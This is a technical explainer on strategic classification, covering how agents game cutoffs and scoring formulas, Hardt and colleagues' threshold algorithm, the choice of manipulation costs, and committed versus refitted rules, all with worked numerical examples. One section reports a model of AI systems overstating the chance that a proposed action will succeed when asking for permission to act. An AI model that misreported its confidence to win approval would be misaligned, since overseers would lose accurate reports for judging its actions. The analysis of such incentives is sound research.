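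### Refitting stops too early

In the regression example, an evaluator who knew nothing about costs could find the right formula by refitting to gamed data. With a cutoff, refitting can fail. Suppose agents can change the feature in steps of 0.01, and the evaluator changes the cutoff only when that would reduce errors in the latest data.

Under the naive cutoff, a fifth of agents display exactly 6, and almost none of them are qualified. Nearly everyone who displays more than 6 is qualified, so the evaluator raises the cutoff to 6.01. Agents with true features between about 4 and 6 then display 6.01, and the evaluator raises the cutoff again. This continues until the cutoff reaches about 7. The agents displaying exactly 7 then have true features between 5 and 7, and half of them are qualified. Rejecting them all would create as many errors as it removed, so the evaluator stops, with 10% of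 agents still misclassified.

The committed rule, a cutoff of 8, makes no errors. Refitting would not change it, but an evaluator who starts from the naive rule and refits never reaches it. In *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) describe a common training method that likewise alternates between computing agents' responses and fitting a new classifier. They say it is unclear how close this method comes to the committed rule in practice, and they develop a way to train for the committed rule directly.

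### Bunching at the cutoff

A published cutoff creates a gap and a spike in the feature values that agents display. With a cutoff of 6, nobody displays a value between 4 and 6, and a fifth of the population displays exactly 6. The values from 0 to 4 and above 6 are unchanged. Under the published formula, the displayed values are spread evenly from 2 to 12, with no gap or spike.

The spike makes this kind of gaming easier to detect. In the regression model, an evaluator can't tell a uniform rise of 2 from a real improvement in the population until the outcomes come in. A spike next to an empty stretch suggests gaming even before then. The evaluator can also get the reach from the width of the empty stretch, and use it to work out the cost of gaming relative to the stakes.

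*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) derives from the standard model that if lenders decide by a credit score, the distribution of scores should spike at their threshold. Letting agents choose slightly imperfect responses spreads out the spike, because some go further than they need to. But none stop just short of the threshold, since that effort would gain them nothing. Both predictions can be compared with real scores.

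### Why one threshold is enough

A cutoff is an obvious kind of rule when there is only one feature. With many features, the evaluator could accept any combination of values, which makes far too many possible rules to try. If costs are separable, the evaluator has to choose only a single number.

Hardt and colleagues start from costs that depend only on where an agent begins and ends. In their admissions example, going from 50 books in the household to 100 costs the price of the extra books. If g(x) is the cost of being in state x, then moving from x to z costs max{0, g(z) − g(x)}. The separable form, max{0, c2(z) − c1(x)}, is slightly more general because it allows different functions for the starting and ending states. Hardt and colleagues also require every agent to have some option that costs nothing.

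Under any published rule, however complicated, the easiest accepted position for every agent to reach is the one with the lowest value of c2, because c2 does not depend on where the agent starts. If that lowest value is s, an agent starting at x gets in if s − c1(x) is below 2, which means that c1(x) is above s − 2. The rule affects who gets in only through s, so the evaluator could replace it with "accept everyone whose displayed c2 is at least s" and admit the same agents.

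In the running example, c1 and c2 both equal the feature itself, so raising the feature by one unit costs 1 and lowering it costs nothing. Suppose the evaluator accepts only agents who display exactly 8. Agents whose true feature is above 8 lower it to 8, and those between 6 and 8 raise it to 8. This rule therefore accepts the same agents as a cutoff of 8.

Hardt and colleagues' main example is a linear cost, max{0, α·(z − x)}, where α lists the cost of raising each of several features by one unit. The best rule is a threshold on α·z, so the costs determine the weights in the published rule, and the clean data determine only the threshold. Suppose a point on a test costs 1 to gain and an extra book costs 0.1. The best rule gives a book one tenth of the weight of a test point, even if books predict success at school just as well. Under a rule that weighted them equally, a family could spend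 just under 2 on books and raise its total by almost 20. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the same money raises the total by less than 2 however the family spends it.

This formula also lets a reduction in one feature offset an increase in another, which is odd for test scores and books but makes more sense for spam. An edit hurts a spammer by as much as it reduces the message's usefulness, so two edits that together leave the message equally useful cancel out. The best filter in this case lets through only messages of little use to a spammer.

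### The algorithm

Hardt and colleagues' algorithm is short because it only has to choose the threshold. The evaluator starts with a description of the costs and a sample of agents whose true features and correct classes it knows.

1. For each agent in the sample, calculate c1 of its true features.
2. Find the highest threshold on c2 that this agent could reach at a cost of no more than 2. Each agent supplies one candidate threshold in this way. Add one more candidate, a threshold so high that nobody gets in.
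3. For each candidate s, count the agents in the sample who would end up in the wrong class after gaming. An agent counts as accepted if its c1 is at least s − 2.
4. Publish the candidate with the fewest errors.

Step 3 does the same job as imputing the gaming in Hennessy and Goodhart's algorithm. Suppose the sample has six agents with true features 1, 3, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 8, of whom only the last two are qualified:

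| Candidate threshold | Sampled agents who get in | Errors out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | All six | 4 |
| 5 | 3 and above | 3 |
| 6.5 | 4.5 and above | 2 |
| 7.5 | 5.5 and above | 1 |
| 8.5 | 6.5 and above | 0 |
| 10 | 8 only | 1 |
| Nobody accepted | None | 2 |

The evaluator publishes a cutoff of 8.5. (The agent at 6.5 would have to raise its score by exactly 2 to reach it, which creates a tie that the proof assumes does not occur.) This cutoff wrongly rejects agents between 6 and 6.5, who make up 5% of the whole population. A larger sample would usually include a qualified agent closer to 6, which would bring the cutoff closer to 8.

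Hardt and colleagues prove how large a sample is enough. The size depends on how far the evaluator will let its accuracy fall short of the best any rule could achieve against gaming, and on how sure it wants to be of staying within that margin. Halving the margin requires a little more than four times as many records, while more certainty requires relatively few extra. Because the guarantee covers every possible population, the required sample can be much larger than a particular population needs. The formula requires about 400,000 records for the evaluator to be 95% sure of coming within ten percentage points of the best accuracy. In the running example 29 are enough, because the algorithm misses by more than ten points only if the sample contains nobody with a true feature between 6 and 7.

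An evaluator may also want to reuse the same records for other purposes. Hardt and colleagues imagine a school that first predicts academic success and is later told to find good student-athletes. A guarantee that covers a whole family of such targets needs extra records, and how many depends on how flexible the family is. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, give another explanation of why separable costs make learning easy. They adapt the VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility that counts the most cases a family of rules can sort into two classes in every possible way. When agents respond with separable costs, the adapted dimension is at most 2, whatever family of rules the evaluator starts with.

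The algorithm also works for targets that no known method can learn well in a reasonable time, even with plenty of data. The evaluator only has to place one threshold, which requires knowing the correct classes of the agents in the sample. It does not have to find the target's pattern, because gaming would blur the fine detail of any rule that copied it.

The best rule against gaming may still misclassify many agents. Suppose a program is meant for people in a middle band, so that only agents with true features between 3 and 5 are qualified. Any rule that admits them also admits everyone above them, since agents can lower the feature without effort. Admitting everyone above 3 misclassifies half the population, so the evaluator does best to reject everybody, which misclassifies 20%. The algorithm finds this rule quickly. The running example allows perfect accuracy only because the qualified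 agents are exactly the ones who can pass most easily.

### Beyond separable costs

Agents may have several ways to game the decision, each with its own cost function. A loan applicant might rearrange their accounts themselves or pay an adviser to do it, whichever costs less. Hardt and colleagues model this as the minimum of k separable cost functions. The evaluator then needs k thresholds, one for each method, and accepts only agents who pass all of them. If it accepted agents who passed just one, everyone would use the method that reached that threshold at the lowest cost.

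The algorithm tries every combination of candidate thresholds, so the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of methods, k. With 1,000 records, there are about a million combinations for two methods and about 10¹⁵ for five. The number of records required grows much more slowly with k.

Any cost function on a finite population can be written as a minimum of separable costs, but this may take up to |X|² separable costs, where |X| is the size of the population. If the cost is a distance and a small number of reference points lie close to everyone, far fewer are enough.

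Hardt and colleagues prove a hardness result for cost functions that are general metrics, meaning that the cost is the same in both directions and is never lower for a detour than for the direct route. For these, finding the best achievable accuracy to within 1/|X|^η is NP-hard for any constant η above zero. No algorithm can do it in time that grows only as a power of the population size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even if the evaluator knows every agent's correct class.

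In the proof, any two agents are either 1.5 apart, which is within reach, or 2.5 apart, which is not. Accepting one agent's position therefore also admits all of its neighbors, including some who don't deserve it. Hardt and colleagues arrange the neighbors so that the evaluator can do better than rejecting everyone only by solving a logic puzzle of a kind known to be hard.

The theorem is about the worst case. If cost in the running example were the absolute distance |z − x|, it would be a metric, yet a cutoff of 8 would still remove all errors. The tolerance 1/|X|^η also shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem does not rule out a fast method that always comes within a fixed margin, such as one percentage point.

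Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that repeatedly improving a rule by changing the decision for one position at a time can also fail. Finding a rule that no single change would improve is PLS-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of local search problems with no known fast general method. Their result also holds for metrics. They leave open how hard it is to compute a refitted rule in Hardt and colleagues' original game, but suspect it may be easier.

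### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half were labelled as spam. The researchers kept the 15 most informative of 60 features and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1. A review is accepted if the classifier labels it genuine.

They set the costs themselves, using a linear cost with only three different coefficients:

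| Coefficient | What it means | Features |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Costly to reduce | Place rating; number of reviews of the place; counts of URLs, email addresses, phone numbers, other contact details and numerals |
| 1 | Costly to increase | Number of followers; ratio of followers to accounts followed; two scores computed by other methods |
| 0.1 | Cheap to increase | Number of words, different words and capital letters; number of reviews the user has posted |

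The coefficients represent lost business more than effort. A spammer can delete a phone number in a second, but customers then won't know whom to call. Hardt and colleagues call the exact values "rather arbitrary".

Hardt and colleagues compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that chooses its weights from the clean data and ignores gaming. The SVM would have done very badly if the simulated spammers had followed the assumed costs exactly. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave their own algorithm the wrong costs. They changed the coefficients at random and added to the true cost a squared-distance term that the algorithm ignored. They also varied how much the spammers would game the classifier. Their classifier was still more accurate than the SVM, even with a small amount of gaming and considerable errors in the costs.

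Hardt and colleagues simulated the gaming, using their own cost function to calculate how each review would change. The experiment shows that the method tolerates some errors in the cost function, but not that spammers change their reviews the way the model assumes. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) later used the same 7,076 examples and 15 features as one of its four test datasets.

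A rule whose weights come only from costs ignores most of the information about spam in the clean data, which is wasteful when there is little gaming. In a second test, Hardt and colleagues therefore mixed the SVM's weights into the assumed costs in various proportions. At one extreme, the weights were entirely the SVM's and the algorithm only moved the threshold. The mixtures were often both accurate and resistant to gaming. This suggests that an evaluator who already has a working classifier could start by keeping its weights and raising the threshold.

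### The predecessor and later versions

The closest predecessor is Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 spam filter model, in which the penalty for changing a message is the squared distance it moves. In its simplest version, the model's predictions resemble those of the regression model more than those of Hardt and colleagues. The sender's loss rises in proportion to the filter's spam score, so each point of reduction in the score is worth the same. If all messages matter equally to the sender, they all shift by the same amount in the same direction, and there is no bunching.

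In another version, the sender gains less and less from lowering a message's score once it is well within the legitimate range, so the sender mostly changes spam. With the smallest penalty for changing messages that Brückner and Scheffer tried, the model predicted that the sender would add or delete about 32 words per spam message, compared with 3 per legitimate message.

They trained their filters on samples of early real emails and tested them on later ones. Across four collections, the second version was significantly better than an ordinary SVM in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. On a collection that covered only about three months, most methods performed about equally well. Unlike the reviews in the Apontador experiment, these emails changed over time, but their senders were responding to whatever filters were in use then, and email content also changes for other reasons.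 The results support allowing for an opponent when designing a filter, but they do not test the predicted response to a particular published rule.

Later work has relaxed most of Hardt and colleagues' assumptions. Sundaram and colleagues let agents differ in how much they want to be accepted. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2024), Ahmadi, Blum and Yang study agents who arrive one at a time and can make only certain changes. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows a change in an agent's features to change their true class. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) covers costs that are uncertain and depend on the chosen classifier.

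The newest extension, *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, September 2026), lets the evaluator choose how often to check each feature as well as how to score it. An agent who fakes a feature then faces the usual cost plus an expected loss, which is the chance of being caught times what the agent would lose. In the running example, suppose the evaluator catches a quarter of fakes and rejects those agents without further penalty. The expected loss is 0.5, so the reach falls from 2 to 1.5. Under the naive cutoff of 6, only agents between 4.5 and 6 try to get in, and a quarter of them fail. The error falls from 20% to about 11% without any change to the published rule.

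## Choosing a manipulation cost function

Lowering an intercept, lowering a slope and raising a cutoff each correct for gaming under a particular assumption about manipulation costs. Evaluators rarely observe these costs directly, so they have to choose an assumption based on what they know about the feature and how agents responded to earlier rules. Some parts of this choice barely affect the forecast, but others can change it several-fold.

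### Absolute or percentage changes

Absolute costs suit a feature such as a test score, where an extra point costs most people about the same. Hennessy and Goodhart consider percentage costs with financial statements in mind. An evaluator who is unsure which to use can look at the spread of the displayed values. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 10 before gaming, and agents facing the naive formula 2 + 0.5x raise it by 2 on average. If each agent adds 2, the displayed values run from 2 to 12 and are no more spread out than before, but if each adds 40%, they run from 0 to 14.

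An evaluator who knows the average push may still guess the wrong kind of cost. If agents add 40% and the evaluator subtracts 1 from the intercept, agents at the bottom score 1 too low and agents at the top 1 too high. Gaming then adds 0.33 to the squared error, compared with 1.33 without any correction. If agents instead face absolute costs and the evaluator lowers the slope to 0.383 but leaves the intercept alone, scores are 0.59 too high at the bottom and 0.59 too low at the top. The added squared error is then 0.11, compared with 1 without correction. Both mistaken corrections get the average right and remove most of the error, but agents at one end of the range score too low.

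A cutoff is even less sensitive to the choice of cost function. Suppose costs follow the quadratic percentage formula and an agent with a true feature of 6 has a reach of 2. Agents with lower features have a shorter reach, so the naive cutoff of 6 misclassifies 17% of agents, instead of the 20% it would misclassify if every agent had a reach of 2. The right cutoff is still 8, because it depends only on the reach of an agent at 6.

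If the cost of a change depends on the starting point, it needs to vary in a specific pattern. Sundaram and colleagues prove that when costs can vary freely, no number of records is enough to guarantee a good linear classifier, even with two features. When a given change costs the same from every starting point, the number of records needed grows only modestly with the number of features.

### How quickly the cost rises

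With one feature and a cutoff, the evaluator needs to know only an agent's reach, the distance at which the cost of moving equals the value of acceptance. The shape of the cost curve doesn't otherwise matter. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) allows the cost to be any increasing function of the distance an agent moves. For example, moving a distance a might cost a, a²/2 or 1.82 ln(1 + a). If acceptance is worth 2, all three functions give a reach of 2, so they all predict a 20% error at a cutoff of 6 and no error at a cutoff of 8.

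For a numerical score, the shape matters a great deal. By the bias formula, halving c multiplies the Goodhart bias by 2^(1/(γ−1)). Doubling what a point of score is worth has the same effect. The last column below gives the largest factor by which the true c can exceed the evaluator's estimate before lowering the intercept does more harm than good:

| γ | Halving c multiplies the reach at a cutoff by | Halving c multiplies the bias of a numerical score by | Correction helps until the true c exceeds the estimate by a factor of |
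|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 4 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 16 |

A small error in c ruins the forecast when costs rise gently (γ close to 1), but even a bad estimate of c is good enough when they rise steeply. The second column qualifies the point about cutoffs. Once an evaluator has measured the reach at the current stakes, they need the shape of the cost function only to predict the reach at different stakes.

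An evaluator cannot determine γ from a single observation. Suppose agents push by 2 when the slope is 0.5. This is consistent with a γ of 1.5 and c = 0.354, a γ of 2 and c = 0.25, or a γ of 3 and c = 0.125. All three give a bias of 1 and the same correction at the current stakes. If the stakes double, the biases become 4, 2 and 1.41, respectively.

Two observations are enough, provided the power formula holds. If agents push by a₁ under a slope of β₁ and by a₂ under β₂, then

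γ = 1 + ln(β₂/β₁) / ln(a₂/a₁).

If doubling the slope from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the push, γ is 2. If the same doubling raises the push from 1.41 to 2, γ is 3. Björkegren and colleagues assume quadratic costs, so in their model the push is proportional to the incentive. An evaluator who makes the same assumption should check it before applying the estimates to much larger stakes.

### Smooth and all-or-nothing responses

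At γ = 1, the push no longer responds smoothly to the slope, because each unit of push costs the same amount, c, and earns the same amount, the slope. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent facing such costs and a linear reward either doesn't move or has no reason ever to stop. If c is 0.6, nobody games the score at a slope of 0.5, but the predicted push is infinite at a slope of 0.7. The same cost function works with a cutoff, because the agent gains nothing by pushing further once it gets in. The running example could therefore use a cost of 1 per unit for the cutoff but needed a cost per unit that rises for the formula.

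At the other extreme, γ grows without limit and every push is one unit. With c = 1 and γ = 100, a push of exactly 1 costs 0.01, while a push of 1.1 costs about 138. In this limit, the cost function amounts to a fixed reach of 1, which links Hennessy and Goodhart's model to strategic classification.

The limit is one unit only because of how the formula measures the push. Replacing a with a/R moves the limit to R. In the running example, R = 2 gives both forecasts: the formula's bias is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the right cutoff is 6 + 2 = 8. Agents then behave differently in the two models only because the rewards differ. Lowering the slope is a weaker defense under a fixed limit than under quadratic costs, because halving the slope cuts the bias to a half rather than a quarter.

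*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that a quadratic cost does not guarantee a smooth response either. It studies agents that report how likely a proposed action is to succeed, such as an AI system asking for permission to act. In the main example, the agent gains from approval and loses an amount proportional to the squared gap between its report and the true probability. If the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, all agents overstate by the same amount, except where they reach the ends of the scale, and subtracting that amount recovers the true probabilities.

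Under the same quadratic cost, a cutoff makes some reports jump. Suppose the evaluator wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is valuable enough that agents will overstate that chance by up to 30 percentage points. If the cutoff is 70%, agents whose true chance is between 40% and 70% all report 70%, and everyone else reports accurately. The evaluator approves the right agents but can no longer tell a 45% chance from a 65% one.

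Lovén and Tarkoma also consider rules under which the chance of approval rises gradually. Such a rule can sort agents perfectly only if it is steep enough. In this example, its steepest slope must be at least 6.67 per unit of report, enough to go from 0 to 1 over an interval of 0.15. Under a rule they plot with 60% of that slope, an agent just above 0.4 overstates by 0.18 and has only a 36% chance of approval. An evaluator therefore has to examine both the manipulation cost and how the reward depends on the score before assuming a smooth response.

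In one example, the right cutoff falls from 0.7 to 0.622 if the penalty for overstating is heavier at high probabilities. An evaluator who chose the wrong cost function and kept the cutoff of 0.7 would wrongly reject agents with true probabilities between 0.4 and about 0.485.

### Trading features off against each other

When a rule uses several features, the evaluator also has to decide how the costs of changing them combine. Suppose it adds up the features and accepts agents whose total is above a cutoff. Changing any one feature by one unit costs 1, and acceptance is worth 2. Three common assumptions agree about agents who change a single feature, but differ about those who change several:

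| Cost of changing several features | Largest gain in the total, 2 features | Largest gain in the total, 25 features |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the separate changes | 2 | 2 |
| The straight-line distance moved | 2.83 | 10 |
| The largest single change | 4 | 50 |

The sum of the changes makes sense as the cost when each change takes separate effort. The largest single change fits better when one effort alters everything at once, as when an adviser rewrites a whole application. An evaluator who has tested features only one at a time has no evidence for choosing between them, and with 25 features the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 25. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's general formula for costs based on distance, the largest gain in score is the reach multiplied by the dual norm of the slopes, which is the most score an agent can gain by moving a distance of one.

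Hardt and colleagues' linear cost also lets a decrease in one feature offset the cost of increasing another. Suppose a school weights books and test points equally, and each point costs 1 to add while each book costs 0.1. A family could give up one point and buy ten books at no net cost, which raises its total by 9. Because the family could repeat this trade indefinitely, no cutoff on the total would keep anyone out.

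An evaluator who doubts that agents get refunds can still use the costs as weights. With weights of 1 and 0.1, a given amount of spending raises the total equally with or without refunds, so the rule admits the same families. Without refunds, however, other weights may do better, and Hardt and colleagues' proof no longer rules that out.

### Is squared distance separable?

Hardt and colleagues write that the Euclidean norm is not separable. Brückner and Scheffer use the square of this norm as their cost. A quadratic cost can still look separable when the rule is linear, as in the setting Björkegren and colleagues study. A short calculation shows that separability depends on whether the rule is fixed.

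A separable cost has the form max{0, c2(new features) − c1(true features)}, and staying put is free, so c2(x) is at most c1(x) for every x. Suppose that moving from x to z and moving from z to x both cost something. Then c2(z) > c1(x) and c2(x) > c1(z). Putting the inequalities together gives

c2(z) > c1(x) ≥ c2(x) > c1(z) ≥ c2(z),

which is impossible. With a separable cost, at least one direction between any two positions must be free. Squared distance charges for both directions, so Hardt and colleagues are right. Forbidding downward moves would not help. Under a separable cost, starting one unit higher saves the same amount wherever the agent is going, as long as both costs are positive. With squared distance, starting at 1 instead of 0 saves 3 on the way to 2 and 5 on the way to 3.

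Now fix a linear rule that accepts agents when β·z is at least t, and let a move of length d cost d²/2. Agents will move up to 2 units, and the most efficient direction raises the score by the length of β for each unit moved. An agent therefore gets in when

β·x > t − 2 × (length of β).

Under a given linear rule, whether an agent gets in depends only on its true score, as it would under a separable cost with a fixed cost per point of score. That cost per point is 1 for slopes of 1 and 0, and 0.71 for slopes of 1 and 1. A separable cost can therefore replace the quadratic one for any one linear rule, but no single separable cost can do so for all of them. An evaluator facing quadratic costs can still find the right cutoff for a given set of slopes by adding the reach, but cannot rely on Hardt and colleagues' theorem to choose the slopes.

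The word "separable" causes some of the confusion, because economists also call a cost separable when the costs of changing different features add up. Quadratic costs are separable in this sense if the features do not interact, which lets Hennessy and Goodhart treat each feature on its own.

Hardt and colleagues' main theorem covers only separable costs, but their paper also extends the algorithm to the minimum of several separable costs and proves its hardness result for metrics, none of which are separable. Hennessy and Goodhart's statement that they "only consider" separable costs is therefore true of the main theorem but not of the whole paper. The extension covers squared distance in principle, but it soon becomes impractical. For a feature with 11 possible values, the general construction uses 121 separable costs, and with only ten records the algorithm would have to compare about 10¹²⁶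 combinations of thresholds. With one feature and a cutoff, the extension is unnecessary because a linear cost with the same reach gives the same answer.

### Learning costs from responses

Some evaluators can measure manipulation costs before they publish anything. Björkegren and colleagues did this in Kenya by randomly assigning people payments to change specific aspects of their phone use. Others can set part of the cost themselves. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, the formula used to pay for accuracy also determines the cost of a false report, so the main unknown is how much agents value approval relative to accuracy.

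An evaluator who can do neither may still learn by publishing rules and watching what happens. Dong and colleagues study this approach for spam filters and similar classifiers. In each round, the evaluator publishes a linear rule, one agent responds, and the evaluator sees the agent's displayed features and then its true class. The evaluator never sees the true features or the costs, both of which can differ across agents. Only agents who deserve rejection, such as spammers, game the rule. These agents maximize their score minus their costs, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, even though the task is classification.

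The evaluator changes its slopes slightly at random, measures the resulting loss, and gradually moves toward slopes with smaller losses. When an agent has not gamed the rule, the evaluator can calculate the best direction without a random trial. The search can get stuck if the loss has several separate low points. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss does not have several separate low points when the cost is a distance raised to a power greater than 1, the same condition that keeps pushes finite.

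"Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences" shows that an evaluator can learn from agents who game its rule without knowing their costs, though slowly. The paper compares the evaluator's total loss with that of the best single rule it could have used throughout, allowing for how agents would have responded to that rule. If a steady share of agents game the rule, the bound on the average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If nobody games the rule, halving it takes four times as many.

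Starting from a rough cost estimate can avoid the worst rounds of refitting. In the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an evaluator who started with least squares and kept refitting went through two disastrous rounds before the rule became usable. An evaluator who started from the flawed cost estimates avoided those rounds. One refit then cut the error from 10.8 to 4.4, and a second cut it to 2.5, close to the error with correct costs.

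### Committing to one rule

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld object that many evaluators cannot experiment like this. A financial regulator may get only one attempt, and trying out a series of exam rules on students may be unethical. A good average over many rounds also does not show how bad any single round will be. They therefore ask how an evaluator should choose a rule if it can publish only one and does not know the costs.

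Their first result is that for any two different sets of relative costs, however close, there is a population for which a rule that is perfect under one set is no better than a coin toss under the other. In the running example, suppose the evaluator publishes a cutoff of 8 because it believes the reach is 2, but the reach is actually 2.01. Unqualified agents between 5.99 and 6 then get in. They make up only 0.1% of an evenly spread population, but if half the population were in that range, the rule would misclassify half of all agents. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all populations, but it shows little about the error in a typical one.

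They also calculate the damage for two equally large classes whose scores follow normal distributions. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, an evaluator who knows the costs misclassifies 2.3% of agents. If the evaluator misjudges the shift in scores caused by gaming by half a standard deviation, the error rate rises to 3.7%. It rises to 8% for a misjudgment of one standard deviation and to 25% for two. Small misjudgments of the shift therefore do little harm here. However, when a feature's unit cost is very low, a small error in that cost causes a large error in the predicted reach, because reach is inversely proportional to cost. If acceptance is worth 2, mistaking a unit cost of 0.02 for 0.01 changes the predicted reach from 100 to 200. The same error of 0.01 in a unit cost of 1 changes it by only 0.02.

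Deliberately assuming that gaming is cheap is no safer, because too high a cutoff rejects qualified agents. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead recommend listing all the costs that seem plausible and choosing the rule whose worst result across that list is least bad. Suppose the evaluator believes that each unit of push costs between 0.5 and 2, so that the reach is between 1 and 4:

| Reach the evaluator plans for | Published cutoff | Error if the reach is 1 | Error if the reach is 4 |
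|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (the midpoint of the costs) | 7.6 | 6% | 24% |
| 2.5 (the midpoint of the reaches) | 8.5 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 (the lowest cost) | 10 | 30% | 0% |

The cutoff of 8.5 has the smallest worst-case error. It comes from averaging the possible reaches, not the possible costs, and would be different if agents were not evenly spread. The same reasoning applies to the bias of a numerical score with quadratic costs. If c is between 0.125 and 0.5, the bias is between 0.5 and 2, so subtracting 1.25 keeps every score within 0.75 of the right value.

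With many features, the evaluator needs an algorithm. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's method finds the plausible cost function that does the most harm to the current rule, adjusts the rule against it, and repeats. The search is fast because costs affect the outcome only through the largest gain in score they allow. The method also adds a penalty proportional to that gain, which discourages large slopes on features that are easy to change. A ridge penalty would have to be much heavier to make the problem solvable, because it penalizes a large slope equally whether the feature is easy or hard to change. The method's guarantee applies to an upper bound on the error rate that is easier to minimize than the error rate itself, and it still holds if costs later change within the plausible range.

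A wide range of possible reaches weakens the guarantee. If the evaluator in the running example allowed for any reach from 0 to 6, the best cutoff would be 9 and the worst-case error would double to 30%. Even a small pilot that rules out the extremes can therefore help more than a better algorithm.

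## Allowing for people who differ in their ability to game

An evaluator who puts the cost of gaming between 0.5 and 2 may mean that everyone faces the same unknown cost, or that it is 0.5 for some people and 2 for others. If everyone faces the same cost, the evaluator can find it with a pilot study and correct the score. If costs differ, the evaluator can know the full range and still not know what any particular person did.

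In the running example, gaming does no lasting damage when all agents face the same known cost of gaming. Lowering the intercept from 2 to 1 removes all of the added squared error of 1, and raising the cutoff from 6 to 8 removes all of the 20% error rate. This suggests that lasting damage comes from heterogeneity, meaning differences in gaming that the evaluator cannot observe, rather than from gaming itself. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, build their model around such differences. Hennessy and Goodhart write that the evaluator in that model cannot eliminate bias because of this heterogeneity. Frankel and Kartik note that in most of Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis, gaming causes no loss of information once the evaluator accounts for it.

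### A numerical score when half the agents cannot game

Suppose half the agents cannot change their feature at all, while the other half still face a cost of 0.125a². In both halves, true features are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the evaluator cannot tell which half an agent belongs to.

Under the naive formula 2 + 0.5x, agents who can game push x up by 2 and score 1 too high, while the others score correctly. The average inflation is 0.5, so the evaluator lowers the intercept to 1.5. Agents who game then score 0.5 too high, and the others score 0.5 too low. The correction reduces the mean squared error above the noise from 0.5 to 0.5² = 0.25.

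No other intercept gives a smaller error with this slope. An agent who displays 6 may have a true feature of 6 and an expected outcome of 5, or a true feature of 4 and an expected outcome of 4. The evaluator can't tell which, so the best it can do is predict something in between. If it knew who was able to game, it would use an intercept of 1 for them and 2 for everyone else, and the error would disappear.

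The evaluator can reduce the error by changing the slope. With a published slope of β, agents who can game push by 4β, so pushes are either 0 or 4β and have a variance of 4β². The true feature has a variance of 10²/12 = 8.33. If the evaluator sets the intercept so that predictions are right on average, the added squared error is

8.33(0.5 − β)² + β² × 4β².

The first term is the fit lost by moving away from the clean-data slope, and the second is the damage from unequal gaming. A flatter slope increases the first term but reduces the second, which depends on the fourth power of the slope.

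To find the refitted rule, the evaluator regresses outcomes on the displayed features. Unequal pushes add variation to the displayed features that has nothing to do with outcomes, which lowers the estimated slope to

0.5 × 8.33/(8.33 + 4β²).

Starting from a slope of 0.5, successive refits give 0.446, 0.456 and 0.455, where the slope settles. The committed rule instead uses the slope that minimizes the added error. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives 16β³ = 16.67(0.5 − β), so β = 0.426.

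| Rule | Published formula | Push by those who can game | Error from changing the slope | Error from unequal gaming | Total added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-data slope, corrected intercept | 1.5 + 0.5x | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Refitted | 1.81 + 0.455x | 1.82 | 0.017 | 0.171 | 0.188 |
| Committed | 2.01 + 0.426x | 1.70 | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.177 |

When everyone could game, the naive formula added 1 to the squared error, and the evaluator could remove all of it. When only half can, the naive formula adds 0.5, but even the committed rule only reduces that to 0.177. The amount of gaming therefore doesn't reliably predict how much error will remain after the evaluator adjusts the formula. If a share p of agents can game, the naive formula adds p to the squared error, and correcting the intercept reduces that to p(1 − p). This remaining error is 0.09 when either 10% or 90%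 of agents can game, and it is highest when half can.

Unequal gaming also changes the ranking, and changing the intercept cannot fix this. If we randomly pick one agent who can game and one who cannot, a slope of 0.5 gives an 18% chance that the one who games has the lower true feature but the higher score. The committed slope only reduces this chance to about 16%.

The added error also depends on which agents can game. Frankel and Kartik expect students with better schooling to have more help with test preparation, whereas sellers who buy fake reviews may also sell worse products. Suppose 75% of agents in the top half of the running example can game, but only 25% of those in the bottom half. Gaming then carries some information about the true feature, and the best committed rule adds only 0.105 to the squared error. If we reverse the percentages, it adds 0.235.

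### Committing to a flatter slope

Frankel and Kartik prove that the committed slope is flatter than the refitted one for a class of linear rules like this. In their model, an agent displays its true feature plus a push proportional to both the published slope and its own gaming ability. The evaluator tries to predict the true feature, so the clean-data slope is 1. In their numerical example, ability and the true feature are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The refitted slope is then about 0.68 and the committed slope about 0.59. The refitted rule already fits its own data as well as a line can, so lowering the slope slightly barely worsens the fit. But it also reduces gaming and makes the displayed features more informative, which improves prediction by more than the worse fit reduces it. The result depends on the evaluator wanting to know the true feature. If the evaluator cares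 enough about gaming ability, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also study well, the committed slope can be steeper.

A committed rule is hard to stick to. In the running example, once agents have responded to the slope of 0.426, a regression on their data gives a slope of 0.460. Switching to that regression line would at first cut the added error from 0.177 to 0.167, but agents would then game more, raising it to about 0.19 even with a corrected intercept.

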